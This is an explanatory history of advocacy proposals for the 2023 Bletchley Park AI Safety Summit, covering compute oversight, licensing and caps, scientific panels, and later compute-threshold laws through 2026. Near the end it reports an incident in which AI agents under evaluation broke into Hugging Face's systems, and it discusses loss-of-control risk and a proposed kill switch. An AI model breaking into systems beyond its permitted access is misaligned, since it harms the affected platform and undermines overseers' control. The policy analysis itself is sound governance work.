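# Think tank and advocacy proposals for the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

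## The summit, the groups that wrote for it, and their advice on guests and agenda

The 2023 AI Safety Summit was the first major international meeting on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It was held on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the English estate where Allied codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it on 7 June during a visit to Washington. In its press release, the UK government cited a warning by dozens of experts a week earlier that AI might endanger humanity much as pandemics and nuclear weapons do.

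The summit's declared subject was "frontier AI", which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit: introduction* (2023) defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and match or exceed the best models of the day. The government's discussion paper of 25 October, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), gave the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. The organisers chose to focus on two dangers of frontier AI. One was misuse, as when a model helps someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control, where an advanced system stops acting in line with human values and intentions.

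On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the meeting:

1. a common understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act;
2. a process for continued international work on those risks;
3. measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
4. areas for joint safety research, including tests of what models can do and new standards;
5. examples of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

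The two-day summit produced four documents. On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which might differ between countries. Two narrower statements followed on 2 November, one on safety testing and one on an expert assessment called the State of the Science report. The fourth document, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), is the fullest record of the discussions. The hosts wrote it in their own name, so it is better evidence of what they heard than of what every delegation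 accepted.

### Who wrote, and for whom

Outside groups began publishing almost at once, though not all for the same reader. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, came first, on 13 June. Its report, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), set out a programme for British AI policy at large, from supercomputers to a national safety laboratory. It appeared only six days after the summit was announced, so Blair and Hague had almost certainly drafted most of it without the meeting in mind. One passage still fits the summit rather well. It calls for Britain to seek a loose, non-binding global agreement on founding principles among all countries, whatever the state of diplomatic relations.

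In July, Garfinkel and Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research centre, wrote *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, which reports on a small expert workshop GovAI had convened. The workshop was held under the Chatham House rule, which forbids attributing remarks to the people who made them. The government took no part in organising it and had not yet published its objectives for the summit. Garfinkel and Heim presented the result as a range of ideas and said explicitly that it was not a consensus.

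*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) is a briefing paper for British policymakers, published in August by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Most of its recommendations concern domestic policy, including enforcement, but Janjeva and colleagues hoped their framework would inform the government's priorities for the summit. They specifically asked for a wide guest list, with experts from many countries and fields and members of communities that automation had already harmed.

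The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sent its advice directly to Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, on 10 September. The non-profit was best known for its March 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments. *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (Brakel, 2023) contained a complete draft declaration, separate advice for Britain, China, the EU and the United States, proposed speakers, and a plan for the months after the summit that included government oversight of computing power.

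Two further proposals, a plan for an International Panel on AI Safety and the demands of the campaign group Control AI, date from October, when the five objectives had been public for about a month or more. *Gradient Institute policy recommendations for the AI Safety Summit* (Caetano and Simpson-Young, 2023), an Australian research body's advice to all participants, appeared later still, on 27 October, five days before the opening.

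The government planned for only about 100 people at the summit, so it sought outside opinion through other channels. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, attributed the limit to the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). Four partners hosted official events in October. The Alan Turing Institute covered British strengths in AI safety and opportunities for international work on 11 October, and the British Academy held a private roundtable on the public good on 12 October. The trade body techUK covered the view from industry on 17 October, and the Royal Society covered risks across the scientific disciplines on 25 October. Clifford and Donelan also answered questions from the public on social media.

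The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023) counts 24 events, including a roundtable for think tanks. It warns that a view it reports might come from a single participant, and that officials had not asked anyone for evidence. It attaches no names to the views, so a reader cannot trace any one group's proposal through these events. Ministers later told Parliament, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), that the talks had let a range of voices be heard "in shaping the key policy decisions", but gave no example. All four partner events came more than a month after the objectives, which suggests modest room for influence, at least on the agenda.

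### What the meeting should produce, and whether China should come

The GovAI workshop identified six kinds of result the summit could produce. States could sign shared statements that, at a minimum, acknowledged extreme safety risks as a global priority. They could take the first steps toward new international institutions. Britain could present its own policies in the hope that others would copy them. Companies could make commitments that competition would otherwise discourage, such as spending a minimum share of their resources on safety or pausing development after a worrying test result. The summit could also raise general awareness of the risks, and its participants could agree to meet every year.

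The summit produced something under most of these headings. The Declaration met the minimum for a joint statement. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing advanced models, and companies accepted some testing of their next models. The weakest results were on new international institutions. The governments founded none, and the closest they came was the State of the Science report. Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues at GovAI called the event "largely a success" in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*. But the July list was so broad that almost any summit that did not collapse would have met much of it.

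Whether to invite China was more contentious among the workshop's participants. Several thought the summit might be the only good chance to bring China into global talks on AI, because the OECD, the G7 and any meeting called by Washington would probably leave it out, and the United Nations, which includes it, moves slowly. They argued that global rules without China would probably fail, since one major AI power without safety policies could endanger everyone else, and export controls on chips would only delay China's progress. They also thought timing mattered, because a country is more willing to adopt rules it helped to write, and Chinese policy might soon harden. Fynn Heide, a participant who studied China, argued that the summit could influence Beijing for the better. Garfinkel and Heim noted, as a sign of Chinese interest, that prominent Chinese academics had signed a recent public statement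 on AI risk.

However, inviting Chinese delegates might make other states and organisations less keen to take part. The delegates might also add to the disagreement, and some subjects would be hard to discuss freely in front of them. Smaller side meetings could reduce these problems, but Garfinkel and Heim did not think they would eliminate them.

Other authors favored inviting China. Blair and Hague compared AI to climate change, on which governments have to deal with Beijing. Brakel called for inviting all the major AI powers and named Brazil, China, the EU, India, Japan and the United States. Caetano and Simpson-Young considered an agreement inadequate unless it included both China and the United States.

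All six of the powers on FLI's list came, and all six agreed to the Declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists the Chinese government, Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yi Zeng of the Academy chaired a first-day session on unexpected leaps in AI capability. The attendance shows no sign of the feared loss of enthusiasm, though delegates may have kept doubts to themselves. Something like GovAI's smaller group did appear on the second day. The UK government credited the agreement on testing to "a number of countries" and the companies, but credited the Declaration to the countries attending. In Washington, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) judged the invitation a gain. In its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, Michael Frank argued that Chinese participation had created a common language for shared interests. He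 doubted that Britain could remain the neutral convener for long, because it was so close to the United States in policy and commerce.

### Weapons, company voices and a return date

FLI asked the hosts to keep autonomous weapons off the agenda. Brakel reasoned that a treaty process was already emerging elsewhere, and that too many subjects could hold up progress on civilian AI. This is compatible with the position of Blair and Hague, who had wanted such weapons included in negotiations in a different forum, for a new UN framework. As FLI wished, military AI was not the main subject on either day, according to the Chair's Summary. Participants noted the risk from military AI, and Britain and others welcomed a separate conference on it that the Netherlands and South Korea had hosted in February. But the hosts had shown little sign of planning to include the subject even before FLI's request.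 On 4 September, six days before FLI wrote, the government had announced that the summit would focus on the dangerous capabilities of the most powerful AI systems, and had not mentioned military uses.

It is harder to judge whether the summit met the request to balance companies against independent experts. The official list has 46 entries under academia and civil society and 40 under industry, which looks balanced. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that 20 of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States. GovAI, CLTR, FLI and the Alan Turing Institute all had places, but the Tony Blair Institute and Control AI are not on the list. Universities and research institutes make up much of the academia and civil society group. It includes no trade unions or consumer organisations, although the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies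 the social effects of AI, had asked for both.

The advice on future meetings differed only in how often to hold them. GovAI's participants had suggested a summit every year, while FLI wanted one every six months and proposed May 2024 for the next. The UK government announced in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would hold the next full one after a year. The Korean meeting took place in May 2024, but the French one slipped to February 2025, and India followed in February 2026. Only the first gap matched FLI's proposed six months, and the next two were nine and twelve months.

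The summits' purpose changed more than their timing. Before the Seoul summit, Garfinkel and colleagues had warned that international forums often decay because once some participants stop making a real effort, others notice and do the same. Seoul kept to the original purpose, with an interim version of the scientific report and safety plans from more companies. France then renamed its event the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus towards investment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, that the organisers confined discussion of the scientific report to a back room and that sessions on company safety plans moved to nearby hotels. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the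 final statement, Britain partly because it found the text too vague on global governance.

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote as a disappointed supporter of the Bletchley agenda, but the two refusals are on record. He advised against steering the Indian summit back to that agenda and preferred separate, narrower channels for security risks. A week before Paris, Velasco, Martinet and a large group of colleagues, including Garfinkel, had proposed a different remedy in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025). They credited the improvised meetings with real achievements and wanted to give them a formal structure, with a secretariat and settled rules for hosting, participants and agenda. India called its event the AI Impact Summit, so "safety" did not return to the title.

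### How wide a meaning of safety?

The longest quarrel before Bletchley concerned what the summit would ignore. On 7 September, three days after the government published its objectives, Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, put the Ada Lovelace Institute's case for a broad definition of AI safety. They sorted harms into four groups:

- accidents, such as a self-driving car crash or a discriminatory sift of job applications;
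- deliberate misuse;
- harms in the supply chain, such as poor working conditions or misuse of personal data;
- structural harms, such as market power in a few hands.

They argued that people expect safety in medicines, food and air travel to cover a wide range of failures, and that AI safety should too. A definition based on extreme risks would leave every existing system outside international governance, even though there was far better evidence of harm from those systems.

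They also objected to "frontier" as a category because it had no agreed test and the frontier keeps moving, which makes it a poor target for regulation. A weaker system in a new setting may also do more damage than a stronger one in a familiar setting. Their colleague Andrew Strait had dismissed the term in July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Some critics suspected companies of using it to keep their current products unregulated.

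The wording partly supports this. When four leading AI companies launched an industry body that July, they reserved the term for models that *exceed* the best existing ones. Read literally, that covers nothing already on sale. The government's wording was "match or exceed", which included the best current models. Confusion still persisted. The government's discussion paper counted the models behind ChatGPT as frontier AI, but two days later Caetano and Simpson-Young, writing in support of the summit's focus, said those models did not qualify.

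The UK government had answered the wider complaint in its introduction to the summit. It did not deny that bias, misinformation and mass automation mattered, but argued that national governments, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were already working on them, and that a short meeting should add to that work rather than duplicate it. This division of labour is reasonable if the other forums produce results. Davies and Birtwistle's partial reply was that basic tools, such as testing before release and clearer accountability, serve both kinds of risk, so a narrow scope gains little.

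The quarrel did not divide neatly into people who feared future catastrophe and people who cared about present harm. In a paper published jointly by CLTR and CETaS, Janjeva and colleagues had argued that it was often more useful to sort AI risks by something other than whether they were existential, and that present harms needed urgent attention too. FLI proposed a session on damage that simple algorithms had already done, with speakers on the Dutch childcare benefit scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme.

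The programme included one session on society, but it covered only the effects of frontier models on elections, crime, online safety and inequality. Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired it. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023: Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (2023), her group used the other camp's language, calling known frontier AI an "existential threat" to democracy and human rights.

On the same day, Schaake joined eleven other organisations and individuals in signing the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). CLTR also signed. The signatories asked governments to prioritise regulating established harms, first by properly enforcing existing laws and then by introducing new ones. They wanted mandatory independent testing, legal liability, routes to redress, and powers for regulators to impose sanctions. They wrote that companies must not assess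 themselves and that the need for more research did not justify delay. They also complained that the hosts had invited only a small part of civil society, and said they could not speak for the communities who were absent.

After the summit, Britain's four national academies took a milder line in *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (Academy of Medical Sciences, 2023), asking for action on immediate effects and longer-term dangers together.

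The Chair's Summary concedes much of this in words. The UK government reported that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and saw no conflict between the two. It listed false narratives, threats to elections, crime, bias and inequality among these harms. For action on them, it pointed mostly to the Council of Europe's treaty negotiations and the G7's work on disinformation. The new AI Safety Institute would study social harms such as bias and misinformation alongside the extreme risks. On binding law, the government recorded only that several participants expected voluntary commitments to need a legal footing "in due course", and it listed the question for later summits.

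## Government oversight of computing power

Several groups that advised on the summit wanted governments to oversee compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. The idea predated the summit. On 6 March 2023, three months before Sunak's announcement, the British government published the Future of Compute Review, in which an expert panel recommended ways to expand the country's supply of computing power. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues objected that the panel had offered no practical advice on how to govern its use. The five authors worked at CLTR, GovAI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and OpenAI, but wrote in their own names.

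Advocates of compute oversight argued that compute is a better target for governance than data, algorithms or skilled people, the other things an AI developer needs. It is centralised, because a few companies make the best chips and a few data centres hold most of them. It is easy to count, in chips or in arithmetic operations. It is also hard to duplicate, whereas anyone who obtains an algorithm or a data set can copy it at almost no cost. A government could therefore watch a handful of very large projects and leave all other AI research alone. *Future of compute review*, earlier evidence to the panel, had said that such oversight would give officials both information about risky projects and a practical way to intervene.

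The OpenAI author was Girish Sastry, and the response quoted the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, supporting government "insight about training runs above a certain scale". OpenAI would have been one of the few companies required to report, which makes the support more credible. But a large company can bear the cost of a licence more easily than a newcomer.

### From conditions on public machines to licences

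The mildest proposal applied only to computers that the state paid for. The review had recommended a national AI Research Resource, a pool of chips for British researchers. Whittlestone and colleagues suggested tiered access, under which anyone who wanted a large share would first have to show responsible use or accept outside review. Blair and Hague took up the idea in June and credited it to CLTR. In their summary they write of "requiring" tiered access, but in the detailed recommendation they only ask regulators to explore it. Either version would hardly have affected the leading companies, which had far more chips of their own. Blair and Hague said the planned pool of 3,000 chips was a tenth of what OpenAI had used to train one model.

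A duty to report large training runs would reach those companies. Whittlestone and colleagues wanted it to apply above a "very high" threshold, for which they gave no number. They suggested a voluntary pilot as a first step and licences as a possible later one. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, designed the pilot. A company would send a report to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, ideally a month before training began and again a month before release. The report would give:

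- the number of operations and the hours of chip time;
- the number and type of chips, and how the company had connected them;
- the location of the chips and the name of the provider;
- the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or weapon design.

A manager and two experts would study the reports and advise regulators and security bodies, but they could not stop a training run. Three companies had just promised Britain early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone thought access alone would not be enough, since the government lacked the staff to run every test itself and would learn some things too late. They also warned that under their scheme commercial secrets might leak and companies might stop looking for risks they would have to report. To keep companies looking, they suggested assurances about how officials could use the information, and possibly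 some protection from liability.

Blair and Hague offered GPT-4's training compute as an example of a threshold, but left open whether government should require reports or only encourage them. *Tipping Point* (Axiotes and Bolland, 2023), published by the free-market Adam Smith Institute, was firmer. It adapted Mulani and Whittlestone's list for a multilateral monitoring system and added compulsory outside audits of the largest or riskiest training runs. It supported this monitoring even though it also called for lower corporation tax and criticised the EU's AI Act as stifling. Axiotes had by then moved to Conjecture, an AI safety company that also employed someone who had co-written Control AI's much stricter plan.

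"Know your customer" checks would add a second source of information alongside developers' own reports, which are reliable only if the developers are honest. A company that rents out computing power would have to identify anyone buying very large amounts of it, much as banks must identify their clients to prevent money laundering. It might compare buyers with a blacklist or ask whether the work could aid human rights abuses. Whittlestone and colleagues expected the rule to affect only a handful of customers, and Blair and Hague repeated the proposal almost word for word. Neither text included a requirement that providers pass their findings to the government, which would have limited the findings' value as a check on developers.

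Brakel, writing for FLI in September, proposed similar measures in three steps. Governments would first map the large concentrations of AI chips in their own countries and the supply chains behind them. They would then require developers to report large training runs. Finally, developers would need a licence for each large run and would have to show that they had taken the required safety precautions. Brakel gave no threshold either. He asked less of the summit than of governments afterwards. His draft declaration would have committed countries to monitor organisations with large amounts of compute, but it did not mention licences.

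A small circle of people produced these proposals, so their similarity is weak evidence of broad agreement. Brakel recommended four of the five people who wrote the March response as experts for the summit's preparatory meetings, three of them on hardware. Blair and Hague cited the response, and Whittlestone co-wrote the plan for the pilot. Yet the advice on her think tank's website, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*, did not mention compute. It asked governments to commit to reporting requirements for AI companies in general, as an achievable and meaningful step.

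### Control AI's global cap

Licensing would still let a careful developer build a larger model. Control AI wanted a ceiling. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, argued that the risk of human extinction from AI comes chiefly from scaling, the practice of building ever larger and more autonomous systems. They proposed two compute thresholds, which would divide AI development into three zones:

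- Below a "danger threshold", for which they gave no number, developers would carry on as before.
- Between the danger threshold and the cap, a developer would first have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low.
- Above the cap of 10²⁴ operations, only a new international body could develop AI.

They called this body MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Scientists from all member countries would study how to control very powerful systems, working in closed facilities on an isolated network. MAGIC would also set and revise the thresholds and maintain a "kill switch", a procedure for halting a training run or withdrawing a model in an emergency. Governments would rehearse the procedure every few months, for instance by arranging with OpenAI to take ChatGPT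 offline for a few minutes. Countries that didn't join could face sanctions and export controls on advanced chips.

Miotti and Wasil called the rule for the middle zone "gating critical experiments". It was meant to put the burden of proof on the developer, as nuclear regulators do when they set a numerical limit on risk and make the operator show that a reactor stays within it. A developer might have to show that it understood how its system reached conclusions, or that the system could not deceive people unprompted. But they admitted that nobody yet knew how to prove an advanced model safe. Until someone found a way, the middle zone would in practice have been closed too.

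They rejected the main alternative, in which companies write their own rules for when to stop scaling. Such rules treat a model as safe until a test shows otherwise, and no complete set of tests exists. No outside body enforces them, and a company may abandon its own rules if it thinks a competitor is behaving more dangerously.

Under the plan, the United States or Britain would impose a national cap and draft a treaty, a second summit would consider the treaty after six months, and most major AI powers would sign within a year. Axiotes and Bolland estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, 22 times the proposed limit. The cap would therefore have prevented companies from training new models on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling.

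### How well compute measures danger

The usual estimate of how much compute a training run needs is a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text from which it learns. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

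6 × 10¹² × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

A training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations is 90 times Control AI's cap but 10% below 10²⁶, a threshold that several governments later chose. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations and cross that threshold, although the extra text would hardly make the model more dangerous.

A compute threshold can miss dangerous models, which is a more serious objection than the awkward cases at its edge. Better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations next year may be far more capable than one trained with that number this year. Miotti and Wasil conceded this. Brakel warned that after the expensive training is over, consumer hardware can be enough to adapt a model for cyberattacks or for designing pathogens. A threshold also leaves out how people use a model,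 an omission the Ada Lovelace Institute criticized in the whole "frontier" category.

Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is the only measure a developer knows in advance. Mulani and Whittlestone pointed out that a company must plan and budget for its chips before it starts training, but discovers many of the model's abilities only during training or later. On this view, a threshold only selects the training runs that officials should examine, and tests then show how dangerous the model is. Mulani and Whittlestone would also have included models below the threshold that had general enough abilities.

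This works well for reporting, where the developer of a harmless model above the line has little more to do than file paperwork. It works much less well for a cap, which would stop a company from training any model above the line, even a harmless one. Miotti and Wasil answered that MAGIC would update the cap as techniques improved. However, the threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve if it is to mark the same level of danger, and rise as budgets grow if it is to affect only the few largest developers. Blair and Hague estimated that training compute was doubling roughly every six months. At that pace, the largest runs would grow from GPT-4's level to 10²⁶ operations in little more than a year.

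### Compute at the summit

The Bletchley Declaration does not mention compute or training runs. In the Chair's Summary, the UK government listed eight "more ambitious policies" for later summits to discuss, none of which is oversight of compute. The closest is a suggestion that governments test models early in their training runs. Officials could do that only if they knew a run was under way, but the list does not include a requirement to notify them.

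The summit agenda included monitoring and licensing as national policies in one first-day session, but the UK government's published conclusions mention neither. The session on loss of control came closer to Control AI's position. Its participants thought that greater restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable in the near term, but they did not link these measures to an amount of compute.

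Speakers at the summit discussed computing power as a cause of AI's rapid progress. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, cited its growth as a reason for safety work, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. Participants also discussed researchers' and poorer countries' need for access to compute. Blair and Hague had distinguished policies that promote such access from those that restrict it and those that monitor how compute is used. Many of the same authors wanted both more supply and more oversight. On supply, Blair and Hague asked for 30,000 chips in the national pool instead of 3,000, and Axiotes and Bolland for a £1 billion reserve of discounted cloud computing. But a government does not learn what private companies are training by buying chips for researchers. Britain has continued to provide compute. In 2026 the law firm DWF described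 how a British company, Cosine, was developing a model on the public supercomputer Isambard-AI.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October, just before the summit, included reporting on compute among its good practices for AI companies. Before training a frontier model, a company could tell the authorities the maximum compute it planned to use, where the chips were and who provided them. It would also explain why the training run did not pose an unacceptable risk. These practices were voluntary. According to the Chair's Summary, participants welcomed the paper.

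The details closely match Mulani and Whittlestone's training run report, but the government may not have taken them from there. Its March white paper had raised the possibility of compulsory reports for models over a certain size, and Mulani and Whittlestone had interviewed officials while preparing their plan, so either side could have got the idea from the other.

### Thresholds in American and European law

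The United States went further. On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. According to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), developers of models above the threshold had to tell the federal government about their training activities, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how it had performed in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their size and location. The order thus contained versions of two of FLI's three steps, mapping and reporting, but no licensing. The model in the worked example, at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, would have fallen below the main threshold.

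President Trump revoked the order, which had required developers to report on training, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A new order in June 2026 expands voluntary oversight of advanced models but does not introduce licensing, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to a model for 30 days before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

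The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and meet extra safety duties, which have applied since August 2025. The developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks despite the compute, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Compute therefore serves as a first filter, subject to other evidence, much as its defenders proposed.

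California's law on frontier developers has used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations since January 2026. It also requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold. California's law also counts the compute that a developer spends on training a model further through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The example model would cross the threshold if its developer spent slightly more than 10²⁵ operations on this further training. The rule closes part of the gap that critics of thresholds had identified, but it does not account for better algorithms. None of these laws requires a licence for a training run.

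Advocates have continued to call for more oversight. Before the Seoul summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, urged governments to treat every model trained on 10²⁵ operations or more as high-risk and to ban its open-source release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes official approval in advance, regular reports from data centres on how customers use them, and an international agreement under which a country without certified rules for frontier AI could not import advanced chips.

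## A scientific panel, a public laboratory and an international agency

Most rules on compute would have been for national governments to make. Several of the same groups also wanted new public institutions, which they usually described by comparison with one of three existing bodies:

- **The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)** assesses evidence. It does no studies of its own. Its scientists review published research on climate change and report the findings to governments.
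- **CERN**, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, does research. Its member states share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone.
- **The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)** checks compliance with rules. Its inspectors verify that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it refers violations to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act.

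Proposals for AI often combined these functions. Blair and Hague wanted a laboratory resembling CERN that would grow into part of a regulator resembling the IAEA, and Control AI's multinational consortium would have both researched powerful AI and enforced a limit on it. But the functions require very different commitments from a government. It gives up almost nothing by accepting a scientific assessment and has to spend money on a laboratory, while an agency with inspectors or sanctions restricts what the country's companies may do.

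### The International Panel on AI Safety

Two weeks before the summit, Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an "IPCC for AI" in the *Financial Times*. They argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023) that lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of the technology they were being urged to regulate. The proposed International Panel on AI Safety would tell lawmakers which models existed, what those models could do, who was deploying them and where the technology might be in three years.

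A fuller version followed on 27 October, with five more authors. One was Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, set out seven design principles:

1. experts from around the world;
2. leadership by scientists, with members from companies, universities, government and civil society;
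3. a focus on safety and security, leaving other subjects to other bodies;
4. impartiality, including protection of companies' intellectual property, so that companies would share detailed information;
5. as little entanglement with politics as possible;
6. internationally recognised benchmarks for tracking progress in AI;
7. stable funding that left the analysis independent.

To stay out of politics, the panel would not take on any power to regulate or make policy, and at first it would only find facts. Suleyman and Schmidt argued that a body that does its own research or proposes policies inevitably acquires conflicts of interest. A panel that did neither would also be cheap to run.

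Suleyman and Amodei led companies that the panel would have assessed. The design suited such companies in some ways, because it protected their trade secrets, imposed no duties on them and gave governments a reason to wait before legislating. Suleyman and Schmidt warned against charging "head first into over-regulating". But the panel would also have given governments an independent check on companies' claims about their own models.

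Six days after the full proposal, the countries at Bletchley agreed to support the State of the Science report. The terms are in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The two designs compare as follows:

| | International Panel on AI Safety | State of the Science report |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A standing organisation that would publish regular assessments | A single report, due before the next summit |
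| Commissioned by | Not specified | The British government |
| Chair | Not named; scientists would lead, not diplomats | Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher chosen by Britain |
| Advisers | Experts from around the world | Representatives of the countries at the summit and other partners |
| Funding | A stable source, still to be found | Britain supplied the secretariat, and so at least the staff |
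| New research | None | None |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The report thus had the limited role proposed for the panel, but not its independence from any one government. Britain chose the chair and provided the staff, which allowed a quick start. An international organisation would first have had to settle its funding, membership and governance, all of which Suleyman and colleagues had left for further discussion.

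### How far the climate analogy holds

Two months before the panel proposal, Janjeva and colleagues had identified a weakness in comparisons with climate science. Most climate scientists agree on the main danger, even when they disagree about the remedy, but Janjeva and colleagues observed that AI experts still disagreed significantly about which risks should come first. The group feared that this confusion would stall useful policy and let the loudest voices, often in industry, set the agenda.

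That disagreement is partly about values, so a review of the evidence cannot fully resolve it. People can accept the same facts and still differ on how to weigh discrimination that is happening now against a catastrophe that may never happen. Suleyman and colleagues avoided the problem by deciding in advance which risks the experts would study, limiting their panel to safety and security. The British government did the same by limiting the report to frontier AI.

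The analogy works better for narrower questions. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is a factual question, and experts who rank the risks differently can still agree on the result of a test. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) has a sensible rule for cases where they cannot agree. Its authors should explain where and why experts disagree, and may record dissenting views if efforts at consensus fail.

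Getting evidence is a separate difficulty for the panel. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, but AI companies hold much of the evidence about their models. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped companies would come to trust the panel enough to report to it. If a company refused full access, the panel would have to rely on public information.

### Two scientific bodies by 2026

Bengio's group published an interim report in May 2024 and the first full one, renamed the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025. The second full report came out in February 2026. AI moves too fast for a yearly report, so the group also issues shorter updates between editions, such as the one in November 2025 (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*).

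More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. The report states that the experts had full discretion over its content. IPCC authors have less freedom because governments approve the summaries of their reports line by line, but this also makes it harder for a government to disown the findings later, an advantage the AI report lacks. Britain still commissions the AI report, and staff of the British institute and of Mila, an AI research centre in Montreal, run the secretariat.

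In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a body closer in form to the one Suleyman and colleagues had wanted. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all regions. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's remit is far wider than safety and security. Its first findings, published on 1 July 2026, covered seven domains, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", partly to complement the panel's work.

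The UN panel has also responded to a single event far faster than the IPCC's multi-year cycle would allow. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. It distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

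The panel avoids policy recommendations, but its choice of wording can still carry political weight. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the definition of AI in the July findings leaves out the people who design and train AI systems. He argued that governments which adopt it will find it harder to hold those people responsible. Salvaggio acknowledged that the panel had elsewhere traced harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The panel went on to criticise current training methods in its September brief.

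### Sentinel and the AI Safety Institute

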